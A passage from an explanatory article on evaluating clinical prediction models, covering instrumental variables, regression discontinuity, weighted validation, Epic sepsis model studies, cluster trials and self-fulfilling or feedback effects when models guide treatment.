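Even without a trial, something unrelated to patients' health may have influenced who was treated. Economists call such an influence an *instrument*. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*, a guide for medical researchers, lists three conditions for an instrument: it must be associated with treatment, share no uncontrolled cause with the outcome, and affect the outcome only through the treatment. A doctor's prescribing habits are a common instrument, which researchers usually infer from the doctor's prescriptions to earlier patients.

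Suppose chance decides which of two teams sees each invented asthmatic. The first team sends 84% to intensive care, as before, and 6.4% of its patients die. The second is stricter and sends 54%, with 30 percentage points fewer in both the severe and the mild group, and 12.8% of its patients die. The effect of treatment is the difference in deaths divided by the difference in treatment:

(12.76 − 6.4) / (84 − 54) = 6.36 / 30 = **21.2 percentage points**

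This is the true average benefit, and the calculation doesn't use severity. But suppose the strict team was stricter only with severe patients, sending 60% of them instead of 90%. The same calculation would then give 30 points, the benefit for severe asthmatics alone. The method measures the effect on patients whom the two teams would treat differently, and the records don't show who those patients are, so it can't replace a model that estimates risk for each kind of patient.

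The method is also imprecise. Pirracchio and colleagues used the specialty of the doctor who decided on admission as an instrument, because anaesthetists and other doctors admitted patients at different rates. The odds ratio for death with intensive care fell back to 0.73, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.45, so the true effect could have been a large benefit or serious harm.

Thomas Valley of the University of Michigan and colleagues ran a much larger study of 1,112,394 pneumonia patients over 64 on Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Respiratory Therapy reports that 30% of them went to intensive care. The researchers' instrument was how much further a patient lived from a hospital that used intensive care heavily than from other hospitals. After adjustment, 14.8% of patients died within 30 days with intensive care and 20.5% on a general ward, according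 to MDedge's *ICU care improves survival without raising costs*.

That finding supports part of the Pittsburgh doctors' explanation for the asthma pattern, since it suggests that intensive care can prevent pneumonia deaths, but it doesn't measure the benefit for asthmatics in the 1980s. Healio's *Discretionary ICU admission for pneumonia improves survival rates* (2015) explains that the researchers also limited their conclusion to borderline patients, whose admission to intensive care depended on which hospital they reached. The estimate doesn't measure the benefit for patients so ill that any hospital would have put them in intensive care.

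Distance is a poor instrument if hospitals that use intensive care heavily are also better in other ways, because those other advantages would also improve survival among patients living nearby. *Intensive care unit versus high-dependency care unit for mechanically ventilated patients* compared intensive care with high-dependency care, which is less intensive, for pneumonia patients on ventilators. Patients living nearer to hospitals that used intensive care heavily had similar characteristics to those living nearer to other hospitals, but the hospitals themselves differed. Using distance as the instrument, the study estimated that intensive care lowered mortality by 10.1 percentage points. Propensity matching gave an estimate of 7.2 points, and the two confidence intervals overlap widely. This is reassuring, although differences in hospital quality could affect both estimates.

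An instrument can also be valid for one group of people and not for another. Valley, Ryan and Cooke (2016), replying to critics in *Intensive Care Unit Admission and Mortality Among Medicare Beneficiaries With Pneumonia*, agreed that it was unclear whether distance would be a valid instrument for patients in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare.

Regional prescribing habits can serve the same purpose. *Comparative effectiveness of second line oral antidiabetic treatments* compared diabetes drugs in England, where the records lacked patients' diet and exercise before treatment. The researchers relied on regional health bodies favouring different drugs, partly because of cost. This method would fail if the regions also differed in other care that affects the outcome.

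### Treatment thresholds

A rule to start treatment when a measurement reaches a fixed value creates another natural experiment. Lengerich and colleagues searched risk curves for sudden jumps as a sign that treatment was affecting outcomes. A *regression discontinuity design* uses the size of such a jump to measure the treatment's effect.

In the invented blood marker example with a strict threshold at 8, recorded risk drops from 16% to 10% at the threshold, so treatment lowers the risk by 6 points at that level. This estimate holds even if the records lack severity, as long as patients just below 8 are like those just above it. *Probing the Effective Treatment Thresholds for Alteplase in Acute Ischemic Stroke* makes this assumption about a clot-dissolving drug that doctors gave only within three hours of the first symptoms. Patients at 2.99 and 3.01 hours should be nearly identical apart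 from the drug. The assumption fails if staff round a time down so that a promising patient qualifies.

*Bayesian regression discontinuity designs* studies British statin prescribing when the guideline set the treatment threshold at a ten-year risk of 20%. Some family doctors used their own criteria, but the design still works if enough of them follow the guideline. Suppose the share of patients treated rises only from 20% to 70% at a marker level of 8. The recorded risk then falls by 3 points instead of 6. Dividing 3 by 0.5, the rise in the share treated, gives 6 again.

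The estimate applies only near the threshold. At a marker level of 12, treatment would lower the risk by 14 points, from 24% to 10%, but the jump at 8 can't be used to estimate that effect. *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology* describes a randomised trial as a special case of this design in which the number that decides treatment is random. Patients on the two sides of the threshold are then alike at any distance from it, so a trial can estimate the average effect for all its patients.

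### How often do records agree with trials?

The study of albumin for sepsis checked observational estimates against trials. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collected 106 such comparisons from 49 studies. In each, researchers had used observational data to imitate a particular trial, including its entry rules and starting point.

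| | All 106 pairs | 62 closer imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two estimates | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Pairs that differed by no more than chance could explain | 79% | 87% |

On average, the observational estimates were almost the same as the trials' (a ratio of 0.97, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.03). But errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average. In about four pairs out of ten, the observational estimate differed from the trial's by 20% or more. The 79% figure is also lenient, because two very imprecise estimates can differ widely and still pass.

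A model for admitting pneumonia patients to intensive care would probably do worse than these figures suggest. Of the 106 pairs, 99 were about drugs and only two came from intensive care. An earlier analysis of 29 pairs had found larger disagreements when treatment started in hospital, and Wang and colleagues found weaker signs of the same pattern. All the researchers also knew the trial's result before they started, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a publicly registered protocol, so some researchers may have adjusted their methods until their results agreed with the trial's.

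A developer usually has no trial result to match. Wang and colleagues cite an older review by Hemkens and colleagues of observational studies published before trials on the same questions. Across 16 comparisons, the observational studies markedly overestimated how much treatments reduced deaths, and their estimates differed from the trial estimates by a ratio of 1.31.

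## Testing whether the model helps

Developers usually test a prediction model by running it on patients who were not in its training data and comparing its predictions with the recorded outcomes. This is usually called *validation*. The new patients were treated too, so a model can fail the test even if it predicts every patient's untreated risk correctly.

### A correct model that looks wrong

Two hypothetical models use asthma as their only feature. One has learned the death rates recorded at the invented hospital, 6.4% with asthma and 9.3% without. The other gives the true risks without treatment, 25% and 12%. A developer tests both on another 2,000 patients with the same outcomes as before.

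| Measure | Model of risk under current care | Model of untreated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths predicted | 157 | 370 |
| Deaths recorded for each death predicted | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Brier score | 0.072 | 0.090 |
| AUC | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the prediction and the label, so a lower score is better. The model of current care does better on every measure, and its calibration is perfect. A hospital that used this table to choose between the models would keep the one that rates asthmatics as safe.

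Published guidelines describe prediction models as aids to treatment decisions, the use for which this test is least suitable. Seminar slides by van Geloven (2024), *Prediction under interventions*, quote two of these guidelines. TRIPOD+AI, a guideline for reporting studies of prediction models, describes the models' primary use as supporting clinical decisions, such as whether to start treatment. PROBAST, a tool for judging the risk of bias in such studies, lists decisions about therapy among the models' uses. The slides also cite a review in which 64% of papers on covid-19 prediction models recommended their model for treatment decisions. Yet following TRIPOD+AI doesn't ensure that a study tests a model for that use. Two 2026 evaluations of a sepsis model, described below, both followed it and compared the model's scores with outcomes under the care that patients happened to get.

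### Testing on patients who went without treatment

A fair test compares each prediction with outcomes under the treatment assumed in that prediction. The developer keeps the patients who followed that treatment plan, weights them to represent all patients, and calculates the usual performance measures with those weights.

For untreated risk, this leaves 1,020 of the 2,000 invented patients. The untreated asthmatics keep their earlier weights, 10 for severe cases and 4 for mild ones. Among patients without asthma, each severe case counts twice and each mild case 1.05 times. The weighted group represents 2,000 patients, of whom 370 die.

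The comparison now gives the opposite result. The model of untreated risk predicts 370 deaths, exactly the number that occur, with a Brier score of 0.147 and an AUC of 0.61. The model of current care predicts 157, so 2.36 patients die for each death it predicts, and it has a Brier score of 0.164 and an AUC of 0.39. Both Brier scores are worse than in the ordinary test because more patients die without intensive care, and chance then has more effect on who lives. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between models evaluated on the same test.

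To get the weighted AUC, the program compares every patient who died with every survivor and weights each pair by the product of the two patients' weights. A severe asthmatic who died and a mild asthmatic who lived count as 10 × 4 = 40 pairs.

Leaving out the weights would repeat the error of training only on untreated patients. Among the 1,020 untreated patients, 118 died, but the correct model predicts 143 deaths, so it would seem to overestimate risk by about a fifth. A model trained only on untreated patients, which estimates the asthmatics' risk at 19.4%, would look perfect. Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, call this unweighted test the subset approach and warn that it is prone to selection bias. They also cite a review of 13 studies on prediction under interventions, none of which assessed how well the predictions performed.

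### Follow-up over months or years

Keogh and van Geloven extend the weighted test to treatments that can start at any time. They combine weights with censoring, which ends a patient's follow-up when treatment departs from the stated plan.

On the invented ward where some patients got worse on the second day, censoring without weights gave a risk of 10.5%. A model that correctly predicted the 19% risk without intensive care would therefore seem to predict almost twice the true risk. Censoring with weights gives an estimate that matches the model's prediction.

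Because a patient's weight grows during follow-up, each measure needs the weight from the right moment:

- For calibration, the developer sorts patients into groups by predicted risk, often ten groups of equal size. In each group, the developer compares the average prediction with the weighted death rate, using the Kaplan-Meier method, a standard way to estimate survival when some patients leave the study early.
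- For ranking, a pair of patients counts only if one died while the other was still in follow-up. Both patients' weights come from the time of that death.
- For a five-year Brier score, a patient who died in the second year has the weight from that time, and a patient still alive and untreated at five years has the five-year weight. Someone who began treatment in the third year drops out of the sum, and the weights of similar patients make up for the loss.

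The developer has to estimate these weights from the new hospital's records, because weights from the hospital where the model was built would be wrong if doctors at the two hospitals choose patients for treatment differently.

Keogh and van Geloven applied the method to liver transplants, where predicted survival with and without a transplant can help decide who gets an organ.

### The same assumptions again

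The weighted test needs the same three conditions as a model of untreated risk built from ordinary records, and the model for the weights must also be right. A false assumption can therefore affect the model and the test in the same way.

If the invented hospital had never recorded severity, the weighted death rate for asthmatics would again be 19.4%. In the test, a model that predicts 19.4% would appear perfectly calibrated, and the correct model would appear to predict too many deaths.

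The test is still worth doing, because it can detect other faults. Keogh and van Geloven designed simulations in which the model was developed in a higher-risk population than the one it was tested on, or was given a badly measured input. A weighted test should detect both problems. The test can also use information that the model doesn't. For example, a hospital may want a model that needs only asthma status, because nobody has assessed severity when the patient arrives, but the test can use severity from the completed record to calculate the weights.

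Chance would also typically move the 25% estimate by about 4 percentage points, so the hospital could easily reject a model that predicted 6.4% but could hardly choose between models that predicted 23% and 27%.

### Borrowing outcomes from a trial

One way to avoid relying on the same assumptions twice is to test the model on outcomes from a randomised trial. But the trial's patients may differ from the hospital's, and this can matter a great deal.

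A hypothetical trial randomly assigns asthmatics to intensive care or an ordinary ward, but only 20% of those enrolled are severe cases. On the ward, 35% of the severe patients and 10% of the mild ones would die, or 15% overall. A model that predicts 25% for every asthmatic would have a Brier score of 0.138 in the ward group. Even though randomisation has removed the confounding, the misleading model that predicts 6.4% would score slightly better, at 0.135, because 15% is closer to 6.4% than to 25%.

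*Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* (Voter, Dahabreh and colleagues, 2025) describes how to *transport* such a result to another population. The developer uses the trial to estimate a model's error for each kind of patient under the stated treatment, then averages the expected errors over all patients in the hospital's records. In the invented hospital, 60% of asthmatics have severe asthma. With that mix, the Brier score is 0.188 for the model that predicts 25% and 0.222 for the one that predicts 6.4%, so the correct model has the lower error.

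This calculation doesn't use the hospital's own treatments or outcomes, which is an advantage if those records are poor. But it requires that trial patients and hospital patients with the same recorded features have the same risk under the treatment. If nobody recorded severity, the developer couldn't adjust for the trial's milder cases. Severity would then distort the estimate for the hospital, even though it couldn't distort the comparison between the trial's two groups. The trial must also have included every kind of patient the hospital sees, unless the developer is willing to extrapolate.

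Voter and colleagues suggest calculating a model's performance twice where the data allow, once from the hospital's outcomes and once from the trial's. A large difference between the two results would show that at least one set of assumptions is false, but not which one. If all the assumptions hold, the developer can combine the two sources for a more precise estimate. The researchers stress that neither set of assumptions can be tested, and that choosing between them requires knowledge of the medical setting.

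### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

The tests so far assume that a prediction comes before the treatment decision. This is easy to arrange for a model that runs once, when the patient arrives. But a hospital warning system may produce a new score every 15 or 20 minutes for days, and some of those scores come after doctors have acted.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Before the signs meet the formal definition, doctors order blood cultures for 80 of those 100 and for 90 of the other 900. A program that flags anyone with a culture order would have an AUC of 0.85. But it can't flag anyone before a doctor suspects sepsis, so its AUC at that earlier time is 0.5.

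In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) looked for this problem in the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used American product. They had its scores from 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, including 3,766 in which sepsis occurred. The model gave a new score every 20 minutes, and the researchers took the highest score for each stay. They then did the same with only the scores from before the patient met the sepsis criteria, and again with only the scores from before any order that suggested a doctor was treating or investigating sepsis. These orders were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use to judge how serious an infection is).

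| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had placed such an order before the patient met the criteria. Before that order, the model ranked patients no better than guessing.

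Copying doctors explains only part of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47, because less information is also available earlier in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 clinical orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so earlier timing alone might explain more than half of the Epic model's loss. Epic's model used antibiotics as an input, which could explain some of the rest.

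An alert that comes after a blood culture might still be useful if it led to faster antibiotics. But when Kamran and colleagues counted scores up to the first order for antibiotics or fluids, including those after cultures and lactate tests, the AUC was only 0.55. Epic replied, according to Becker's Hospital Review, that other organisations had studied the same model within different clinical workflows and had published positive effects on patients. Effects on patients are a reasonable final test of a model, but Epic's reply doesn't contradict the timing result.

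### The updated sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. Counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture lowered the new version's AUC slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. At Michigan, where the old version had scored 0.47 in the earlier study, the new version scored 0.80. The two studies defined sepsis differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large improvement.

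Two features of the study may have raised these figures. The researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, which removed between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Doctors also received the alerts while treating patients, which could have affected who was labeled as having sepsis. The study defined sepsis as signs of organ failure plus a suspected infection, and the records count an infection as suspected when a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics. If a doctor does both because of an alert, that can help create the sepsis label that makes the alert look correct. This probably didn't happen often, because sepsis rates stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced the model.

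Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by running the new version on 198,494 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing clinicians the scores. With the same definition of sepsis, the AUC was 0.89, so live alerts can't be the main reason for the good results elsewhere.

Dutta and colleagues then applied the Michigan timing test. Using only scores from before the first lactate order lowered the AUC to 0.75. Using only scores from before cultures or intravenous antibiotics didn't lower it, but this is only weak evidence for the model. Under this definition, sepsis begins at the culture or the antibiotic, so the ordinary test had already excluded most of the later scores. The lactate result is also hard to interpret, because the cut-off seems to have changed which patients were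 compared as well as when the scores were taken. Another measure of accuracy, which tends to rise when more of the tested patients have the outcome, went up from 0.24 to 0.38.

The mix of patients also affects the AUC. In about two-thirds of the visits, people went to an emergency department and then home, and few of them had sepsis. A model can easily rank these people below septic patients. Among people admitted to hospital from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75.

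### One score per patient, or every score

All these studies reported an AUC based on each patient's highest score before sepsis began. A patient who has one high score on Monday and develops sepsis on Friday therefore counts as a success, even if hundreds of scores in between were low. Ward staff have to decide whether to act on the current score, before they can know which score will be the highest of the stay.

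The alternative is to treat every score as a separate prediction. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods for the second version of Epic's sepsis model over 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 with one score per patient and 0.62 with every score. The share of alerts that were correct fell from 14.5% to 4%.

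Wong and colleagues found a smaller drop. The AUC was between 0.75 and 0.86 when they tested each score as a prediction of sepsis within the next four hours. Even so, staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 high scores to find one followed by sepsis in that time. Many of those scores would belong to the same few patients, so a hospital can reduce the work by silencing repeat alerts for some hours.

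A developer can avoid most of these problems by testing predictions at the times when doctors would use them to make decisions. If doctors review patients every four hours, the test should use the scores available at those reviews, and only for patients whose doctors haven't yet acted. Doctors can't reproduce at the bedside a test that sets prediction times by counting back from the start of sepsis, because they don't know when sepsis will start.

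### Randomising hospitals

An accurate and timely prediction may still not help anyone. According to van Geloven, the benefit also depends on the threshold for action, whether staff follow it and whether the treatment works. The most direct test is a trial that randomly assigns where staff use the model and then compares patients' outcomes.

Such trials often randomise wards or whole hospitals instead of patients, because a doctor who sees alerts for some patients may start to treat the others differently. If beds are scarce, patients with and without alerts also compete for them.

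Suppose a group of hospitals like the invented one uses the misleading asthma-only model to assign intensive care places, while doctors at similar hospitals decide for themselves. With 2,000 patients in each group, about 282 would die with the model and 157 without it. Chance would typically shift this difference of 125 deaths by about 20, so the harm would be obvious. The trial would reveal it even if nobody had recorded severity, because nobody has to estimate what would have happened to a treated patient without treatment.

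Benefits are harder to detect. The model with the exact untreated risks would reduce deaths by a fifth, from 157 to 126. That difference of 31 would typically vary by about 16 by chance, so a trial of this size would miss the benefit about half the time. A real trial would need even more patients, because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient there adds less information.

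*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies related to nursing, ten of which evaluated a machine-learning system in use. One was a trial by Scott and colleagues of a warning system for septic shock in four children's emergency departments. It had a *stepped-wedge* design, in which every site starts without the system and the sites switch it on in random order. Before the switch, the software ran without showing staff its alerts. Among 1,331 visits, the main outcome, early treatment for sepsis, occurred in 39.0% with visible alerts and 38.9% without. The alerts also made no material difference to septic shock or the time until antibiotics. If staff give the same treatment at the same time, there is little reason to expect better outcomes, however accurate the warnings are.

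An earlier trial, by Shimabukuro and colleagues, randomised individual patients in two intensive care units. Mortality was 12.4 percentage points lower with a machine-learning sepsis alert than with the existing rule-based one, and the average stay was 10.3 days instead of 13.0. But the trial had only 142 patients, so the difference in mortality amounted to about nine deaths. Such a large benefit from changing the alert would need to be confirmed in a bigger trial.

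Hospitals more often compare outcomes before and after they introduce a model, which is much weaker evidence because other things change at the same time. Verma and colleagues studied CHARTwatch, a Canadian system that warns staff when patients are getting worse. After it was introduced, the risk of death in hospital was 26% lower among patients not in palliative care. They then compared this change with the change on wards without the system. The estimated reduction was similar, at 21%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 50% reduction to a 24% increase. CHARTwatch may well save lives, but these data can't rule out that it has no effect.

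### Comparing patients on either side of the alert threshold

A hospital that can't run a trial may be able to use a regression discontinuity design based on the model's score. If staff get an alert at a score of 65, the design compares patients just above and just below 65.

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this method to study the Epic Deterioration Index at Stanford Hospital. The index combines 31 measurements into a score from 0 to 100. On four medical wards, a score of 65 triggered an alert telling the patient's nurse and doctor to meet, go through a checklist and consider preventive steps. These wards admitted 9,938 patients from January 2021 to November 2022. The main analysis used the 963 whose highest score was within 7 points of the threshold.

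The outcome was escalation of care, meaning a call to the hospital's rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care, or a cardiac or respiratory arrest. At the threshold, the alert reduced escalations by 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). It had no clear effect on deaths in hospital. The estimated reduction was 0.4 points, and the interval ran from a 6.4-point reduction to a 5.6-point increase.

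Several checks support the design. Patients who scored just above and just below 65 were similar in age and other illnesses, and scores didn't bunch on one side of the threshold. Before the alerts began, escalations didn't jump significantly at 65. But the result is fragile, because the confidence intervals began to include zero when the researchers included patients more than 9 points from the threshold.

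Using each patient's highest score also poses a problem, because the alert can affect that score. Suppose a patient reaches 66, staff respond, and the score stays below the 80 it would otherwise have reached. Gallo and colleagues expect such cases to make the alert look less effective, since they place sicker patients just above the threshold. But they could also make it look more effective, because the patients whose scores stop at 66 would include those whom the alert helped most. The researchers found no sign that alerts had lowered many patients' highest scores.

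The choice of outcome also needs care, because two of the three kinds of escalation are decisions by staff, who knew about the alert. Staff who have just met to discuss a patient may see less need to call the rapid response team, even if the patient is no better. Fewer transfers to intensive care could mean that fewer patients got worse, or that doctors kept patients on the ward whom they would otherwise have transferred. Deaths did not clearly increase, which is mildly reassuring, but the interval is too wide to rule out an increase.

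The study tested the alert, the meeting and the checklist together, and the index itself isn't especially accurate. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, a comparison based on 362,926 patient visits, it did worse than NEWS, a simple score that staff can work out without a computer. At their high-risk thresholds, the index gave a median of one hour's warning, compared with eight hours for NEWS. The index may therefore have helped patients by prompting a useful meeting, and a better score might have helped more.

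A threshold study can also miss the most dangerous kind of error, a low score for a severely ill patient, because it measures the alert's effect only on patients who score close to 65. If a model had learned that asthma lowers risk, severely ill asthmatics might score 30 and be in neither of the study's groups. The study could correctly find that the alert helped patients near the threshold even though the model gave low scores to others who needed help more.

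### Thresholds and models that change

The usual threshold design assumes that the model and the threshold stay fixed, but hospitals update both. A clinic might raise its threshold because too many people qualify for a prevention programme, or retrain its model on recent patients. After retraining, earlier patients' treatment and outcomes influence later patients' scores. Two people with a score of 15% may not be comparable if their scores came from different versions of the model.

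Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, propose a solution that calculates the score each patient would have had under every earlier version of the model and threshold. It then estimates how outcomes vary with this whole set of scores, separately for patients who did and didn't get the intervention. The difference between the two estimates, averaged over patients near the current threshold, is the effect of the intervention there. If nothing has changed over time, each patient's scores are identical and the method becomes the ordinary threshold design.

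The researchers tested the method on simulated patients in a heart disease prevention programme. The first 400 patients got a referral if their predicted ten-year risk was above 10%. The programme then adjusted the threshold after every 100 patients so that about 30% would qualify, and the threshold settled at around 18%. The method estimated that a referral raised attendance at a preventive visit by 24.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 19.3 to 28.8). The true effect in the simulation was 24.7 points.

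To use this design, a hospital has to keep every old version of its model, along with the inputs needed to run each version on later patients. The method also assumes that the kinds of patients who arrive, and how they respond to treatment, stay the same throughout the study. This is easy to arrange in a simulation but much less likely over several years in a clinic, where changes in patients or treatments are often the reason for updating the model.

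## What happens once the model guides treatment

Suppose the invented hospital starts using the model whose only feature is asthma, and gives intensive care to anyone whose predicted risk of death is above 8%. The model predicts a risk of 6.4% for asthmatics and 9.3% for everyone else, so asthmatics no longer qualify and all other patients do.

| | Deaths per 1,000 before | Deaths predicted | Deaths per 1,000 with the model in use |
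|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 64 | 64 | 250 |
| No asthma | 93 | 93 | 30 |

Total deaths rise from 157 to 280, even though the hospital now fills 1,000 intensive care places instead of 980. The AUC drops from 0.55 to 0.27, so the model ranks patients much worse than guessing would. Anyone who compares predictions with deaths in each group will notice the error quickly, because the model predicts about 6 deaths among the first 100 asthmatics and about 25 occur.

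The harm is easy to see because this hospital treats the patients with the worse forecasts. Treatment makes them do better than predicted, and the patients who lose it do worse. Some hospitals instead withhold treatment from patients with poor forecasts. Outcomes then move towards the predictions, and a harmful model can look more accurate than before.

### A harmful model whose accuracy improves

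A prediction is *self-fulfilling* when using it changes care in a way that makes the predicted outcome more likely. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. A medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise using it less. The centre decides to give it only to the patients who are likely to live longest, assuming that the side effects are justifiable for them. Researchers therefore train a model to predict six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing.

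Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops giving them radiotherapy. But these tumours also respond better to radiation. In the example, slow-growing tumours don't respond at all, so the centre treats only patients who don't benefit.

The following invented numbers, for 1,000 patients of each kind, show how this affects accuracy.

| | Six-month survival, everyone treated | Six-month survival, model in use |
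|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% |
| AUC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 200 more patients die within six months, yet the AUC goes up. The model already predicted worse survival for these patients than for the others, and withholding treatment widens the actual difference in survival. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better than expected.

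Doctors use some forecasts to decide whom to treat. Prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, such as the Manchester score, are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that is expected to be futile. Using such a score can harm these patients if the treatment would have helped them, and a forecast of survival under past care doesn't show whether it would.

### What a change in AUC can reveal

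Van Amsterdam and colleagues formally define a model as *harmful* for a group if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one, and as *self-fulfilling* if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment. The second definition is broader than the everyday meaning because it includes models that help. For example, if the centre had treated nobody before and began treating patients with a good forecast, a useful treatment would widen the gap in outcomes between them and the other patients and raise the AUC.

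The proofs assume a single feature with two values, such as fast or slow growth. They also assume that the old policy was to treat everyone or no one, that the new policy treats one group and not the other, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes, so it is possible to work out whether the change harmed patients.

| Who gets treatment with the model | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
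|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good forecast | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor forecast | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor forecast | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. The last row covers a new preventive drug for high-risk patients. If the drug works, it lowers their risk towards everyone else's, and the AUC falls.

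How accurate the model was on past records doesn't appear in the table, and it makes no difference to the result.

The table is useful only when nobody knows whether the treatment helps the group whose care has changed. If doctors already know that it helps both groups, they don't need the change in AUC to judge the new policy, because taking the treatment away does harm and adding it does good.

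The restrictions don't undermine the paper's claim that a harmful model can keep a good AUC, because one example, however simple, is enough to show it. In the researchers' numerical experiments, which also used only one feature, harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. But the restrictions do limit the table, which can't be used where the old policy was mixed, as it is in most hospitals. In the invented hospital, doctors had sent 84% of asthmatics and 14% of other patients to intensive care, so the model changed treatment for both groups. As a result, 186 more asthmatics and 63 fewer other patients died, and a single change in AUC could not show both effects.

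The researchers leave continuous features and mixed policies to future work. They recommend the table only for checking afterwards whether a model did harm, when a hospital has deployed it without a proper evaluation.

### Calibration before and after

Checking calibration would have revealed the problem with the radiotherapy model, because it predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues note that researchers check calibration much less often than discrimination.

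They also prove that, in their setting, a model can be well calibrated both before and after deployment only if, for each group, either treatment stayed the same or the treatment has no effect on the outcome. If the model predicted 40% survival for a group and was well calibrated both times, then 40% survived both before and after deployment, so the group's survival hasn't changed.

Part of this also holds for models with many features. If the mix of patients stays the same, the model predicts the same number of deaths before and after it starts guiding treatment. If it is calibrated both times, the actual number of deaths must also be the same. Among patients with the same score, using the model could still have helped some and harmed others, but it can't have saved lives overall.

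A model that stays calibrated can still be useful for treatment decisions, because a treatment can matter in ways that the label doesn't record. The researchers go too far when they conclude that such a model is useless. Suppose the cancer centre had instead stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with slow-growing tumours. Survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, and the model would have remained perfectly calibrated. Using it would also have spared 1,000 people the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them.

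### Models that appear to fail because they work

A successful model can lose accuracy because doctors prevent the events it predicts. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019), in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…*, warn that once staff respond to predictions, the distribution of outcomes may change. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in ward patients with sepsis. If prompt treatment prevents the drop in blood pressure, the prediction counts as a false alarm.

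In a hypothetical ward of 1,000 patients, 100 have a 40% risk and trigger an alert, while the other 900 have a 5% risk and don't. The table shows how the AUC changes as the response to the alert becomes more effective.

| Risk after an alert, with treatment | Cases prevented | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 40% (treatment does nothing) | 0 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 20 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 30 | 0.54 |
| 5% | 35 | 0.50 |
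| 0% | 40 | 0.45 |

The alert appears most accurate when it prevents no cases. When it prevents every case among the patients it flags, its AUC is worse than random guessing. Balcarcel and colleagues worry that clinicians will lose trust in such a model and stop using it.

A falling AUC can also mean that the model really has deteriorated, perhaps because the hospital changed a laboratory test. The first check is whether treatment follows the alerts. If staff ignore nearly all of them, prevention can't explain the decline. Confounding by indication would also distort a check of whether 40% of the patients whose alerts staff ignored still develop low blood pressure, because staff are more likely to ignore an alert when a patient looks well.

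### Retraining on altered outcomes

When a model's accuracy drops, developers usually retrain it on newer records. If the hospital acted on the old model, those records include the effects of its predictions.

On the invented ward, the extra treatment lowers flagged patients' risk from 40% to 10%, so the records show a 10% risk for them. If the alert threshold is 20%, a model retrained on those records flags nobody, the extra treatment stops, and the risk goes back to 40%. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, compare this to flu vaccination. A risk assessment leads to widespread vaccination, a later assessment finds that flu is now rare, and someone concludes that the vaccine is no longer needed.

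The same can happen with a single risk factor. In another of their examples, a model learns that a certain drug raises the risk of emergency admission, so doctors take patients off it. If the developer retrains the model on the prescriptions from before the change and the admissions from after it, the drug looks safer than it is.

This is the same mistake as the asthma error, but now the hospital's own model has produced the misleading treatment pattern. Sperrin, Jenkins and colleagues (2019) warn in *Explicit causal reasoning is needed to prevent prognostic models being victims of their own success* that updating a successful model makes the error worse.

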